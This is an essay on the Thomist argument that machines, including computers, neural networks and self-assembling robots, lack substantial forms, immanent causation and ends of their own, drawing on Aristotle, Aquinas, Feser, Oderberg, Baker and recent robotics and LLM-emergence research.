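# The Thomist argument that machines lack immanent causation and natural ends

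## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Thomism is the school of philosophy based on the principles of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, and through him on those of Aristotle. Some Thomists hold that a machine has no ends of its own. In their view, a chess program does not tend towards checkmate as a vine tends towards water, even though the vine has no mind and the program may play better than any human. People want checkmate and have arranged silicon and metal to achieve it. The Thomists' reasons are metaphysical and concern what sort of thing a machine is, and whether its activity, including computing, belongs to the machine or depends on the people around it.

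The best-known defender of the view is Edward Feser, an American philosopher in the neo-Scholastic tradition, the broader modern school that includes Thomism. David Oderberg, who teaches philosophy at the University of Reading, has given an account of what separates living things from everything else. Michael Augros of Thomas Aquinas College has applied the same principles to artificial intelligence in a ten-part podcast, *The Mind and the Machine*.

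None of them depends on predicting what machines will fail to do. According to *Our Coming AI Dominion* (2026), a viewer's blog post on the podcast, Augros grants that machines can perform almost every task that humans can, possibly better. In an interview for the National Catholic Register's *No, AI Doesn’t Have a Soul*, he said that AI systems use "purely mechanical calculations" to produce what in a human being would be the effects of understanding, such as speech or music. He compared them to a thesaurus, which contains more words than its reader does but knows none of them. A more capable model is therefore not direct evidence against the view.

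### Nature and art

The argument starts from the second book of Aristotle's *Physics*, which distinguishes things that exist by nature, such as animals, plants and water, from things that exist by art (skilled making), such as beds and cloaks. A natural thing has in itself a principle, or source, of change and rest, but a bed has none insofar as it is a bed. It falls when dropped and rots in the damp because it is made of wood.

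Aristotle adds that the inner source must belong to the thing because of what the thing is. When a doctor cures himself, the source of the cure is inside the patient, but only because this patient happens to be a doctor. By the same reasoning, a clock is not a natural thing merely because its driving spring is inside the case.

The best-known illustration is a buried bed, which Aristotle takes from the sophist Antiphon. If someone buried a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not a bed. Antiphon concluded that a thing's real nature is its material and that the arrangement is incidental. Aristotle agrees about the bed but replies that living things are different. A human being comes from a human being, whereas a bed does not come from a bed, so a living thing's form has a better claim than its material to be called its nature.

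Thomists restate all this in terms of two kinds of form, and Feser (2014) holds in *Welcome to the machine* that Aristotle's distinction is really between these two kinds. A *substance* is a single unified being, such as a tree, a dog or a quantity of water. Its *substantial form* is the principle that makes it the kind of thing it is and gives it powers beyond the sum of its parts' powers. An *accidental form* is an arrangement or feature that existing substances take on, such as a new shape given to a piece of wood. Who or what produced the thing is secondary. New breeds of dog and water made in a laboratory have substantial forms even though people produced them. A heap of stones at the foot of a hill has only an accidental form, even if nobody put it there. (Feser thinks that some industrial materials, such as Styrofoam, are also substances.) So a Thomist cannot conclude that a machine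 is not a substance merely because people built it.

Some scholars of ancient philosophy doubt that the resulting doctrine is Aristotle's. Johnson, in a review of *Aristotle's Revenge*, Feser's 2019 book on the philosophy of nature, complains that it discusses Aristotle's own arguments very little and lists only one of his works, a 1930 translation of the *Physics*. He would call the position Aristotelian-Thomistic. His point about the label seems fair. It need not undermine the argument about machines, since a doctrine of forms that owed more to Aquinas than to Aristotle would support that argument equally well, but it does mean that citing the *Physics* is not enough to establish the doctrine.

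### A hammock of living vines

Feser's stock example contrasts a liana, a kind of vine, with a hammock that Tarzan makes by tying living lianas together. Feser (2011), in *Nature versus art*, develops the example while arguing against intelligent design theory, whose proponents compare organisms to watches and outboard motors. Feser (2023), in *Substance, teleology, and intentionality*, returns to it and gives three ways to distinguish the vine from the hammock.

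One way to tell a natural object from an artifact is to ask where its principle of change lies. A vine sinks roots, draws up water and climbs towards the forest canopy without help. A hammock that Tarzan makes from living vines keeps its shape only as long as he reties what has come loose and prunes what has grown. If he stops, the vines go on growing as vines do and spoil the hammock.

Another approach is to look at the thing's powers. Feser holds that a liana's distinctive powers do not reduce to the sum of the powers of its cells, molecules or atoms. The hammock's powers, however, reduce to those of the vines together with Tarzan's intention to use them as a hammock. The strength of the vines explains why the hammock bears a sleeper's weight, and the intention explains why bearing a sleeper is its purpose. The claim about the liana is much more contentious than the one about the hammock.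 A biologist who expected to explain growth from cell chemistry would reject it, and Feser leaves the full defence to another book, *Scholastic Metaphysics*.

Finally, rooting and climbing are ends the vine has by its own nature, while serving as a bed is an end Tarzan gives it.

Feser thinks these tests are connected because the vine's form comes first and determines which ends the vine tends towards. The vine reaches those ends by exercising its powers. To make the hammock, by contrast, Tarzan starts with an end, a place to nap, which determines how he must tie and prune the vines.

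The example is vivid partly because the living vines keep growing out of place, which a machine's materials do not do. Feser addresses this by supposing that the vines are dead. They then have the form of some kind of wood instead of a liana, and they stay where Tarzan puts them. But wood has no more tendency to be a hammock than living vines had, and its durability would serve many other things equally well. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on powers and ends, because dead vines mostly do not need the constant upkeep by an outsider that the first test relied on as an outward sign.

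Machines are like the dead hammock. A robot vacuum cleaner needs little tending and drives itself back to its dock to recharge. One reader who commented on Feser's 2014 post could not see why a Roomba lacked the kind of ends that an organism has. Feser's remarks there about a watch suggest how a Thomist would answer. The bits of metal in the watch are substances, but only as bits of metal. They tend by nature to conduct electricity and to bend without breaking, but not to be gears or to tell the time. An organ, by contrast, belongs to a larger substance. When a commenter in 2011 argued that eyes and cells too have only accidental forms, Feser replied that an eye in a living body is part of a whole rather than a separate thing, and that the one substantial form of that whole informs the eye's matter.

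Some things are neither substances nor artifacts. An *artifact*, in the Thomist sense, is one or more substances that someone has arranged for a purpose. An *aggregate* is a collection whose powers are only those of its parts, and on which nobody has imposed a purpose. Feser imagines that Tarzan forgets about the hammock, the vines die, and the knots loosen until only a tangle of fibre lies on the ground. The tangle is an aggregate. If it happens to hold back running water, it works like a dam, but neither people nor beavers built it as one. Living vines that have fallen into the shape of a hammock by chance are also an aggregate, and Feser likens them to a trail of ants that looks vaguely like a word. By the same reasoning, a working computer assembled by a freak accident would be an aggregate, and as a computer it would have no end until somebody found a use for it.

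A commenter on the 2023 post imagined hammering one rock down to the size of his palm, picking up another that natural forces had broken to the same size, and throwing both at rabbits. He objected that hammering could not take away a substantial form that the other rock keeps. On the Thomist view it doesn't, because both rocks are stone and have whatever substantial form stone has, and their size is accidental. Another commenter added that the hunter imposes an end on either rock by using it as a missile, whether or not he has hammered it. The objection would succeed against a division of the world into man-made things and everything else, but Feser had already rejected that division in 2014.

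### Kinds of causation and kinds of end

The argument about machines uses the idea of *immanent causation*, which is activity that begins and ends in the same agent and perfects it, meaning that it brings the agent nearer to the full condition of its kind. Growth is the usual example, and Thomists count thought as another.

*Transeunt causation* (some authors call it "transitive") is activity that passes from one thing to another, as when a fire heats a pan. The heating takes place in the pan and does not benefit the fire.

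A *natural end* is a goal that a thing tends towards because of what it is, as an acorn tends towards becoming an oak. An *imposed end* is a goal that a thing serves only because a maker or user directs it there, as when Tarzan uses vines to support a sleeper. Philosophers also call these intrinsic and extrinsic teleology.

Natural ends are very common on this account. In *Aristotle's Revenge*, Feser identifies at least five levels of them. The lowest is the bare tendency of a cause towards its characteristic effect, as the phosphorus in a match head tends towards flame. Above it come inorganic processes with several stages, such as the water cycle, then the unconscious life of plants, the conscious life of animals, and human thought and action. Most natural ends therefore involve no awareness, so showing that a machine is not conscious does not show that it lacks them. A machine's materials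 also have natural ends, since the copper in a processor tends by nature to conduct electricity. But Thomists deny that the processor, as a processor, has a natural end.

In the 2023 post Feser connects ends with meaning. He draws on a distinction that John Searle, a philosopher of mind, made about *intentionality*, the directedness of a thought or a sentence towards what it is about. A thought has meaning in itself, while a written sentence has meaning only through the conventions of people who use the language. Without those conventions, it would mean no more than a random string of letters. Dark clouds "mean" rain only in a manner of speaking. Feser sees the same pattern in physical things. He holds that a vine's directedness is built in, like a thought's, while a hammock's comes from outside it, like a sentence's. A tangle of fibre, like a cloud, only appears to be directed at something.

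Feser cites an opponent, Daniel Dennett, who had no sympathy for Aristotle's natures or for Searle's intrinsic meaning. Dennett held that if the physical facts are all the facts, there is no fact about a thing's natural function, just as there is none about a word's meaning. On that view it is not a fact that the heart is for pumping blood. Feser thinks this is incoherent, but a critic could use it to reject his argument at an early step. Someone who denies that anything has natural ends will agree that a computer has none, but will add that a vine or a human body has none either.

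Atomism would have a similar effect. Feser, who thinks atomism false, remarks in the 2014 post that if it were true, atoms would have substantial forms and everything larger would have only an accidental form. Trees and dogs would then have only accidental forms, as watches do. The contrast between organisms and machines therefore requires that organisms themselves have substantial forms, not just that such forms exist somewhere in nature.

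### The argument in steps

No single text sets out the whole argument. The version below is a reconstruction from several authors who wrote for different purposes.

1. Machines have only accidental forms (the form premise).
2. The activity of machines is only transeunt: their parts act on one another, and no machine acts on itself so as to perfect itself (the causation premise).
3. What a machine computes is observer-relative, that is, true of it only because someone uses or interprets it in a certain way, as being money is true of a banknote (the computation premise).
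4. Therefore any end that a machine serves comes from its makers or users.

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the argument. Its plastic and copper are substances, and engineers arranged them to clean. The battery drives the motor, the motor turns the wheels and the wheels push against the floor, each part acting on the next. Some of the voltages in its circuits count as a map of the living room because engineers chose to let them stand for walls and furniture. A Thomist concludes that a clean carpet is the owner's end, not the vacuum cleaner's. A critic would probably first point to the recharging, which at least looks like something the device does for itself.

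The form premise is Feser's, and all three posts contain it. In 2011 he listed computers, watches, cars, cups and doorstops as things whose characteristic tendencies come from outside. In 2014 he called a machine a paradigm of merely accidental form. In 2023 he wrote that computers have accidental forms, derivative ends and reducible powers, and that thinking of the mind as a kind of computer is a category mistake. The posts are mainly about intelligent design, how technology affects the way city dwellers see nature, and Searle, rather than computers. Feser lists the computer among other artifacts and offers little to persuade a reader who doubts that it is like a doorstop in the relevant respect.

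The causation premise comes from Oderberg, who defines life by immanent causation, and Augros, who applies the idea to machines. According to *Our Coming AI Dominion*, Augros argues that the parts of a machine act on one another from outside, that all truly cognitive acts are immanent, and that only an organism has the unity such acts require. This is a viewer's brief summary of ten episodes, so it is better evidence for Augros's conclusions than for his reasoning. The blogger adds his own argument that a body would not help, because a robot's limbs are as external to one another as the parts of a computer, and a robot would avoid fire only if programmed to.

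The computation premise has a more complicated history. Searle argued that nothing computes except relative to an observer. Feser took up the subject in a 2016 paper, "From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again", but he defends a conditional thesis. As Feser (2017) summarizes it in *Science, computers, and Aristotle*, notions such as algorithm and software apply within physics, biology and neuroscience only if an Aristotelian philosophy of nature is correct. He thinks that philosophy is correct, so he can hold that there is computation in nature, and Johnson reports that he affirms in *Aristotle's Revenge* that computation is intrinsic to physics.

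Feser is therefore a poor source for the claim that all computation is observer-relative. The argument requires only that computation in machines is observer-relative, and his 2014 post gives this some support, since it mentions computers together with cups and Frisbees and calls the functions of such things "observer-relative". A Thomist could say without contradiction that a cell follows a program by nature and that a laptop does so only relative to its users, but he would then have to explain the difference.

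*Aristotle's Revenge* supplies the distinction between natural and imposed ends on which the conclusion rests, and Feser's posts apply it to artifacts. According to the viewer's report, Augros similarly says that machines cannot originate goals and that humans have to supply them. His point is slightly different because it concerns where a machine's goals came from, which is part of its history, whereas having a natural end depends on what kind of thing the machine is.

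The numbering reflects only the order of presentation. The three premises might support the conclusion independently, or one might support the other two. Feser, Oderberg and Augros were not assembling this argument, so they had no reason to say which.

### The separate argument that the intellect is immaterial

Thomists also argue that the intellect is immaterial, so no arrangement of matter could think. This argument is easily confused with the one about immanent causation and natural ends. Thomas Aquinas College reports that Augros presented a version at the Oxford Union on 25 February 2026, arguing from universals and answering four objections. In outline, such arguments start from the fact that we can grasp what a triangle is in general. Any triangle in matter is a particular one, with sides of a definite length, so the grasping cannot be the act of a bodily organ. Feser has defended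 a different version, which starts from the premise that the physical facts never settle what a thought means. He mentions it in the 2023 post but sets it aside, which he can do because the comparison of substances with artifacts does not use it.

The liana shows why this argument is separate from the argument that the intellect is immaterial. A liana has no mind, yet Thomists credit it with a substantial form, immanent causation and natural ends, so a machine without these lacks something that a plant has. If the argument for immateriality failed and human thought were wholly the work of the brain, a human being would still be an organism with ends of its own, and the failure would not make a computer more than an arrangement of metal and silicon. The separation is less clean in Augros, who counts thinking among the immanent operations and infers that machines cannot think. But that inference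 depends on the machine's lack of unity and needs no premise about whether the intellect has a bodily organ.

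## Styrofoam and bread as manufactured substances

Feser does not think that being man-made settles whether a thing is a substance. This view has a precedent in Aquinas, who thought that bakers produce a substance whenever they bake a loaf.

### Bread, dogs and laboratory water

The remark about bread occurs in the *Summa Theologiae*, in an article on the Eucharist titled *Whether the substantial form of the bread remains in this sacrament*. According to Catholic doctrine, consecration changes the substance of the bread into the body of Christ but leaves its accidents, such as its colour and taste. Aquinas considers the objection that bread is artificial, so its form is an accident and must remain with the other accidents. He answers that human skill can produce a substantial form, but only by using natural powers, as when fire bakes flour and water into bread. He thought that art could produce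 frogs and snakes in the same way.

Many interpreters have nevertheless credited Aquinas with the flat claim that no artifact is a substance. Stump (2003), in *Aquinas*, gives the usual reasoning. Someone who fits a metal blade to a wooden handle joins two things that already exist, and each remains what it was, so the axe has only an accidental form. In "Substance and Artifact in Thomas Aquinas", Rota (2004) argues from three neglected passages that Aquinas's position was more nuanced. As Marmodoro and Page (2016), in *Aquinas on Forms, Substances and Artifacts*, report his reading, skill never produces a substance by its own power but does produce one by working through natural principles. A carpenter decides where every plank of a table goes. A baker decides when the loaf goes into the oven, but the heat turns the dough into bread. (Rota uses "artifact" for anything that skill produces.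 In the narrower Thomist sense, a loaf is not an artifact at all.)

Feser's laboratory water and new breeds of dog fit this pattern. A chemist ignites hydrogen, but the water forms because hydrogen naturally tends to combine with oxygen. Breeders choose which dogs mate, but the dogs themselves reproduce. One reader of Feser's 2014 post asked about *E. coli* modified to produce insulin, which, unlike a hammock of living vines, doesn't need anyone to keep restoring it. Another reader answered that the bacteria are still substances and apparently still *E. coli*, since a new trait need not make a new kind of thing. On this view, a bacterium can have its own natural ends while also serving a drug company's purposes.

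In *Aristotle watches Blade Runner* (2015), Feser applies the same reasoning to replicants, the manufactured workers in the film *Blade Runner*. He finds the film ambiguous about what they are. If they are robots underneath, they have accidental forms, like clocks and toaster ovens. But they contain biological material, and it seems that even an X-ray would not identify a replicant. This suggests that they have the unity of an organism, and so a substantial form. Replicants would then be rational animals, which for an Aristotelian means human beings, though with exotic origins. The form premise therefore rules out natural ends in machines, but it leaves open whether a company could manufacture something that has them.

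Marmodoro and Page give more weight to a thing's origin. They argue that, for Aquinas, a craftsman's contribution to a product means that its form is not fully responsible for what the product is. A few products may be about as unified as substances, but on this account they do not owe that unity to their form alone. This may be a good reading of Aquinas, who elsewhere reserves the title of genuine substance for things that come into being by natural means. As metaphysics, though, it might have the awkward implication that two chemically identical glasses of water differ in how unified they are because a chemist made one of them.

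They also complain that Feser's distinction between natural and imposed ends doesn't settle whether a magician's frog has froglike tendencies of its own or whether the magician imposes them by using it. Feser's treatment of replicants suggests that if the frog hunts and breeds as frogs do, those tendencies belong to it, whatever the magician wanted it for.

### Wholes that do more than their parts

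Since a thing's origin does not determine whether it is a substance, Thomists look at its powers. Stump gives a more exact version of the test Feser applied to the vine's powers. A whole is *emergent* if and only if its properties and causal powers are not simply the sum of those its constituents have individually, outside the configuration of the whole.

Stump doubted that emergence would separate substances from artifacts because Styrofoam, a product of human design, seemed to her "closer to water than to axes as regards emergence". Feser sees no problem here, since he thinks that plastic and glass probably have substantial forms too. The example is more complicated than either suggests, because Styrofoam is polystyrene, a plastic, full of gas bubbles. When manufacturers link small styrene molecules into long chains, the bonds within the molecules change and a liquid becomes a solid with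 new powers. That resembles the formation of water. But the foam keeps coffee warm mainly because it traps gas, and plastic with bubbles in it looks like an arrangement of materials rather than a new substance. A careful Thomist might say that the polystyrene is the substance and that its being foam is accidental.

Marmodoro and Page object, more seriously, that Stump's definition admits too much. A compass, an astrolabe or a computer can do things that none of its components can do alone. The definition compares the whole with its parts taken separately, so anything their arrangement contributes counts as more than the sum. By that standard even a syllable would count as a substance. Aquinas, following Aristotle, points out that the syllable BA is not identical to the letters B and A, because the letters survive separation and the syllable does not. He argues in the same way that flesh is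 something more than its elements. The reasoning may be sound, but it cannot show that flesh is a substance unless syllables are substances too.

If the parts' contribution instead includes whatever they do when arranged in a certain way, the test becomes so strict that water may fail it. Some nineteenth-century thinkers took the properties of water to be emergent because nobody could explain them from hydrogen and oxygen. Twentieth-century chemists found an explanation in which every step describes something the parts do, and Stump (2013) goes through it in *Emergence, Causal Powers, and Aristotelianism in Metaphysics*. An oxygen atom shares a pair of electrons with each of two hydrogen atoms. Oxygen's other outer electrons repel these shared pairs and push the hydrogen atoms closer together. The resulting molecule is slightly negative on the oxygen side and slightly positive on the hydrogen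 side, so the positive side of one molecule attracts the negative side of the next. These weak attractions, called hydrogen bonds, give water its strong surface tension and its ability to dissolve other substances.

Stump still counts water as a substance because the oxygen and hydrogen atoms lose the electron structures they had in isolation, and a single new configuration of all the matter replaces those structures. In an axe, the metal and wood remain what they were. What happens to the parts is a better guide than a comparison of powers alone, and it suggests a usable version of the test. A whole has only an accidental form if its components remain the things they were and their ordinary behaviour, in that arrangement, accounts for everything the whole does.

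### A watch, a computer and a trained network

In a mechanical watch, a coiled spring pushes a train of gears, a catch lets the gears advance one tooth at a time, and the gears turn the hands. The spring would uncoil in the same way on a workbench. A watchmaker can take the watch apart and reassemble it without any piece becoming a different kind of thing. The pieces and their arrangement account for the motion of the hands, but telling the time also requires a person to read the hands.

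The same steps apply to a computer, though it looks like a harder case because it does something more impressive. In a circuit that adds two binary digits, one component, called a gate, produces the digit to write down, and another produces the digit to carry. Neither gate adds by itself, so the pair passes Stump's test as she words it. But an engineer who knows what each gate does and how the wires run can work out every output in advance. The transistors inside the gates let current through or block it according to the voltage they receive, as they would on a test bench, so the components stay what they were and their behaviour accounts for the result.

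Modern processors complicate the comparison with a watch, since nobody assembles them from loose transistors. Manufacturers form billions of transistors in one piece of crystalline silicon, partly by adding traces of elements such as boron and phosphorus that change how it conducts. A Thomist could accept that silicon treated in this way is a new substance with powers of its own, like polystyrene, but a useless lump of the same material would then be one too. The silicon is a processor because of the pattern of its regions, and that pattern is an accidental form, like the shape of a marble statue.

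A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs by a very long series of simple calculations, using adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers usually start with random weights and train the network by repeatedly changing them so that the outputs improve. Training changes the contents of the chips' memory but does not turn the chips into a new material, and the memory cells go on storing charges as before. When the trained network translates a sentence, no single weight translates anything, just as no single gate adds. But anyone with the weights and enough patience could work out the same translation with pencil and paper. The same network can also run on many computers at once, so it is hard to say which physical thing would be the substance.

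Engineers often cannot explain why a particular set of weights gives a particular answer, but this gap in human understanding does not show that the network has an irreducible power. One reader of Feser's 2014 post, asking what an "irreducible power" was, distinguished it from an unreduced one. A power is unreduced if it happens not to be the combined effect of several substances. Calling it irreducible makes the much stronger claim that no group of substances could ever produce the same effect. The reader had found a real weakness in the test, because it is difficult to see how anyone would establish the stronger claim, whether for a network or for a vine.

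Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI*, considers whether a network might still count as emergent. He imagines a text-correcting program that begins, without specific instruction, to recognise words missing from its dictionary, and he allows that someone might call this new disposition irreducible. He denies that such dispositions amount to natural ends, first because they derive from purposes that engineers introduced. This reason is weak, because breeders have purposes too and their dogs are substances. His second reason is that AI systems are sophisticated aggregates of parts with only an accidental unity, though he uses "aggregate" more loosely than Feser does. This reason is sound if the description of the chips and weights above is correct.

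### Emergent abilities in large models

Machine-learning researchers use "emergent" differently. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples was arithmetic, where scores stayed close to zero until models passed a certain size, then rose sharply.

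Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often came from the method of scoring. If a five-digit answer earns credit only when every digit is right, and errors in the digits are independent, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3 per cent (0.5 to the fifth power). One that gets each digit right nine times in ten will score about 59 per cent. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden jump on whole answers. When the researchers gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

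The critique did not settle every case. Rosie Zhao and colleagues, in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), trained models repeatedly from different random starting points and found tasks on which the results fell into two clusters, success and failure. Larger size changed the odds of success, so a single series of models can seem to jump. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that a jump in scores is not enough for emergence as scientists of complex systems understand it. They look for a new internal organisation that allows a simpler, higher-level description of the system. Temperature, for example, summarises the motion of a gas's molecules but is not a power the gas has beyond theirs.

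Most of this dispute is about whether researchers can predict a large model's scores from those of smaller models. The answer doesn't affect the Thomist argument, because artifacts can change abruptly, as a circuit does when someone connects the last wire, and things that Thomists credit with a substantial form can change gradually, as a seedling does when it grows into a tree. The higher-level organisation that the Krakauers and Mitchell describe is more relevant to the Thomist question, but even if a simpler description captures what the parts do together, the parts may still be doing all of it.

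### Explaining a cell by its molecules

A critic can apply this reasoning to living things. If a network has only an accidental form because its parts account for its outputs, then a cell seems to have only an accidental form too, since molecular biologists explain its growth by enzymes, membranes and DNA. The contrast between organisms and machines would then disappear, as it does under atomism.

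The critic can find some support in history. Aquinas thought that a magnet's attraction for iron exceeded anything its elements could do, but physicists now explain it by the alignment of electrons. Scientists have also explained properties of water that once seemed mysterious. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner showed that juice pressed from ground-up yeast could ferment sugar without any living cells, although many of his contemporaries had thought that only a living organism could do this.

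Thomists reply that the parts of a substance exist in it only *virtually*, meaning that their powers remain, at least in part, but they do not exist there as substances in their own right. In *Actus and Potentia* (2015), Freddoso says that a living thing takes up elements and minerals, which contribute their powers while its one substantial form governs the whole. Aquinas Online's *Natural Philosophy and Chemical Processes* argues that if sodium and chlorine existed as such in table salt, their characteristic properties would be present. Sodium reacts violently with water and chlorine is poisonous, yet people put salt on their food.

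Thomists hold that while a molecule belongs to a cell, the organism is the only substance there, and the molecule's activity is the organism's activity. They can therefore accept everything that biologists discover about molecules and still deny that it shows the cell to be a collection of them. This is a stronger claim than that a thing stops being a part when it no longer helps to compose the whole, to which, as Rooney (2023) notes, nobody would object.

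The reply does block the inference from "the parts explain it" to "there is nothing there but the parts". It is most convincing for salt and water, where the components visibly change. The evidence from cells supports it less well. Buchner's juice fermented sugar much as live yeast does, and biochemists routinely purify enzymes that go on working in a test tube. If the absence of sodium's properties shows that sodium is not present as such in salt, then finding an enzyme's usual properties in a cell ought to suggest that the enzyme is present there as such.

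A Thomist could answer, with Freddoso, that powers can survive when the substance that first had them does not. But then a part's usual behavior can never show that it has kept its own form, and a defender of machines may say that a gear exists only virtually in a watch. *A Thomistic Approach to Chemistry*, a post on a discussion forum, makes a stronger claim, that the powers of hydrogen and oxygen affect the properties of water without fully determining them. That would exclude the watch from being a substance, provided its gears fully determine what it does. But the claim also depends on chemistry, and chemists' success in calculating the properties of molecules from electrons and nuclei makes it risky to rely on.

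Robert Koons, a defender of Aristotle's account of form, holds that only substances have fundamental powers. This principle helps only someone who already knows which powers are fundamental.

The most promising difference between the cell and the watch is that a cell builds its own enzymes and replaces them when they wear out, while a watch does not make its gears. The cell's parts are therefore there because of what the whole does. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it concerns the kind of activity a cell carries out, so a Thomist who relies on it is already using the idea of immanent causation to support the form premise.

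### Baker on the essence of artifacts

The American metaphysician Lynne Rudder Baker rejected the ranking of natural substances above artifacts. In *The Ontology of Artifacts* (2004) and *The Metaphysics of Everyday Life* (2007), she held that when a sculptor carves a block of marble, a new thing comes into existence. The marble *constitutes* the statue but is not identical to it. In Baker's view, everything has a *primary kind*, which is what it most fundamentally is, and nothing can lose its primary kind and still exist. A watch's primary kind is watch, so if someone crushes it, Baker would say that an object has ceased to exist, while Feser would say that some bits of metal have lost an accidental form.

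If Baker is right, being a watch is more than a modification of some metal, and the form premise is in doubt. But this does not show that the watch has ends of its own. On her account, an artifact's primary kind involves a *proper function*, which is the purpose its makers intended, so a watch that has never worked is still a watch. Telling the time can therefore be essential to the watch and still be an imposed end, since the watch has that essence only because somebody meant to make a thing for telling the time.

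Baker thought that an object could depend on people's intentions in this way and still be as real as a rock. A Thomist might disagree, but the argument about machines does not require him to, because it concerns whose ends a machine serves, not how real the machine is. On Baker's view, a robot vacuum cleaner is a genuine object that could not exist without being a cleaner, and it is a cleaner because engineers intended it to clean. Anyone who claims that it has an end of its own needs an account of function that does not refer to the engineers' intentions.

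## A plant, a robot that adds parts to itself, and immanent causation

The parts of a living thing have functions that do not depend on anyone's intentions. A vine's roots serve the vine, whatever a gardener wants from it. According to the causation premise, machines have no such functions, because their parts only act on one another, while a living thing acts on itself and for its own good.

### Aquinas on self-movement

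In *Question 18. The life of God*, part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas asks which things are alive. He first considers an objection based on Aristotle's remark that movement is like a kind of life in all natural things. If that were literally true, rivers and falling stones would be alive. He answers that living things "determine themselves to movement or operation of any kind", and that we call anything else living only by comparison. People call a running stream living water, for example, because it looks as though it moves itself.

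This may seem to conflict with Aristotle's view that every natural thing, water included, has an inner source of change. Aquinas answers that water has its own tendency to fall but does not set itself falling. Whatever produced the water gave it that tendency, and it falls as soon as nothing holds it up. A vine does more, since it draws in water and makes new tissue from what it takes in.

Aquinas adds that being alive is an essential predicate, not an accidental one. For a vine, to live is to exist as the kind of thing it is, so a vine that dies ceases to be a vine rather than just losing a feature. On this view, nobody could bring a machine to life merely by giving it one more ability.

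In the *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas ranks natures by how inward their products are. Lifeless bodies come lowest because they can only act on one another, as fire makes more fire by changing another body. He finds the first traces of life in plants, whose sap turns into seed inside them. But this process is not wholly inward, because it starts with moisture that the roots take from the soil and finishes with a fruit that drops off and grows into another plant. Animals rank higher because sensation, though it begins with something outside, ends within the animal, in imagination and memory. The intellect ranks higher still because it can reflect on itself.

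Aquinas's example of seed is a little surprising, because seed benefits the next plant more than the one that makes it. A process can happen inside a thing without being for that thing's benefit, and modern Thomists have had to say more about benefit.

### Oderberg's definition

An older textbook, *Christian Philosophy* by Louis de Poissy, defines immanent action as action that begins and ends in the agent. In "The Great Unifier", his chapter in *Neo-Aristotelian Perspectives on Contemporary Science* (2018), edited by Simpson, Koons and Teh, Oderberg adds the requirement that the activity serve the agent's "self-perfection".

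An organism meets this requirement if it tends, consciously or not, towards the best state open to a thing of its kind in its surroundings, even if it isn't striving towards an ideal. He also requires the purpose to be the agent's own in a strong sense, meaning that the agent must have the purpose and that achieving it must contribute to the agent's good.

The location of an activity would not be enough to pick out living things. Tugby (2020), in *Organic Powers*, gives examples from other metaphysicians who use "immanent" more loosely. One is a radioactive atom, which decays without any outside trigger. Another is a spaceship coasting through space by inertia, an activity that begins and ends in the ship but does not benefit it.

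A feeding vine satisfies all three parts of Oderberg's definition. Its roots take in water and minerals, and its leaves use sunlight to make sugar from water and carbon dioxide. The vine then builds the sugar into new leaves, roots and stem, which let it gather more light and water. Many of the steps are transeunt, since the roots act on the soil and one tissue passes sap to another. As Tugby explains, Oderberg accepts that digestive organs likewise act on one another and that an animal's excretion affects its surroundings, but he counts digestion as immanent because it takes place within the animal and benefits it.

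A thermostat shows why a causal loop is not enough for immanent causation. In an old-fashioned model, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the furnace. As the room warms, the strip straightens and opens the switch again. The strip's activity thus affects the strip itself. But keeping the room at 20 degrees doesn't benefit the thermostat, which would last at least as long if it were stored unused.

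### Robots that attach other robots

Engineers have built machines whose activity sounds much more like a vine's. In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) describe robots that grow by taking in other robots. They use the term "robot metabolism" for a process with two conditions. The robot must grow by its own abilities, with no physical help except from robots made of the same components. Its only outside inputs may be energy and material in the form of robots or robot parts.

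The robot's basic unit, the Truss Link, is a motorised bar that weighs 280 grams and can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. Columbia Engineering says a magnetic construction toy called Geomag inspired it. A ball-shaped magnet at each end turns freely to line up with the magnets of other links. When a link contracts fully, it pulls its magnets into their shells and detaches.

The main experiment used seven links on a carpeted course 3.9 metres long. Three links joined into a triangle and three into a three-pointed star. The triangle then attached the star to form a diamond with a tail. This flat robot crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. It then picked up the seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

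On a ten-degree downward slope, the stick made the tetrahedron about 66.5 per cent faster. Each crawling cycle covered less ground, about 0.20 of a body length instead of 0.27, but took 16 seconds instead of 36. The tetrahedron with the stick also tended to turn away from its path, and its speed varied much more. Growth did not always make the robots faster. A triangle crawled at roughly a quarter of the speed of a single link, although unlike the single link it could steer.

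A person controlled the links in every physical experiment, using a keyboard to send commands or to start scripts that ran without checking the results. The tetrahedron was difficult to form. Over 37 attempts, the operator learned to control the robot while the team adjusted the obstacle and flattened the carpet. The sixth attempt after the last adjustment succeeded.

Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each, with random commands to the links, to find out what would happen without a skilled operator. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 per cent of the runs, though usually not by the route the physical robots had taken, since a triangle and a star existed together in only 9.2 per cent. No run produced a tetrahedron. The researchers argue that more runs would eventually have produced one, so that links could "grow" even if they acted at random. They may be right, but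 with no successes in 2,000 runs, the chance in any one run is probably below about 0.15 per cent.

The team also tested repair. When a link's battery runs low, its program makes it contract and detach, which the researchers compare to the programmed death of cells in an animal. A tetrahedron attached itself to a fresh link and dropped the "dead" one, which rolled down the slope. The tetrahedron then toppled twice to pick up the replacement. In another experiment, a tetrahedron on a raised platform reached down through a slot and lifted a flat group of links, helping them form a second tetrahedron. Once the team had settled on a set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts.

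### Which part of the definition the robot fails

The activity has to begin with the agent. In the physical experiments, a person at a keyboard started it, so the robots did not meet this first condition. This failure looks temporary, because the team hopes to add sensors and train controllers that would let links assemble themselves, and a link with a low battery already detaches without a command. The definition also cannot require that nothing outside the agent trigger the activity, because sunlight triggers much of what a vine does. A Thomist might say that even a self-controlled robot only carries out what its programmers began, but this objection concerns where the robot came from rather than how it works.

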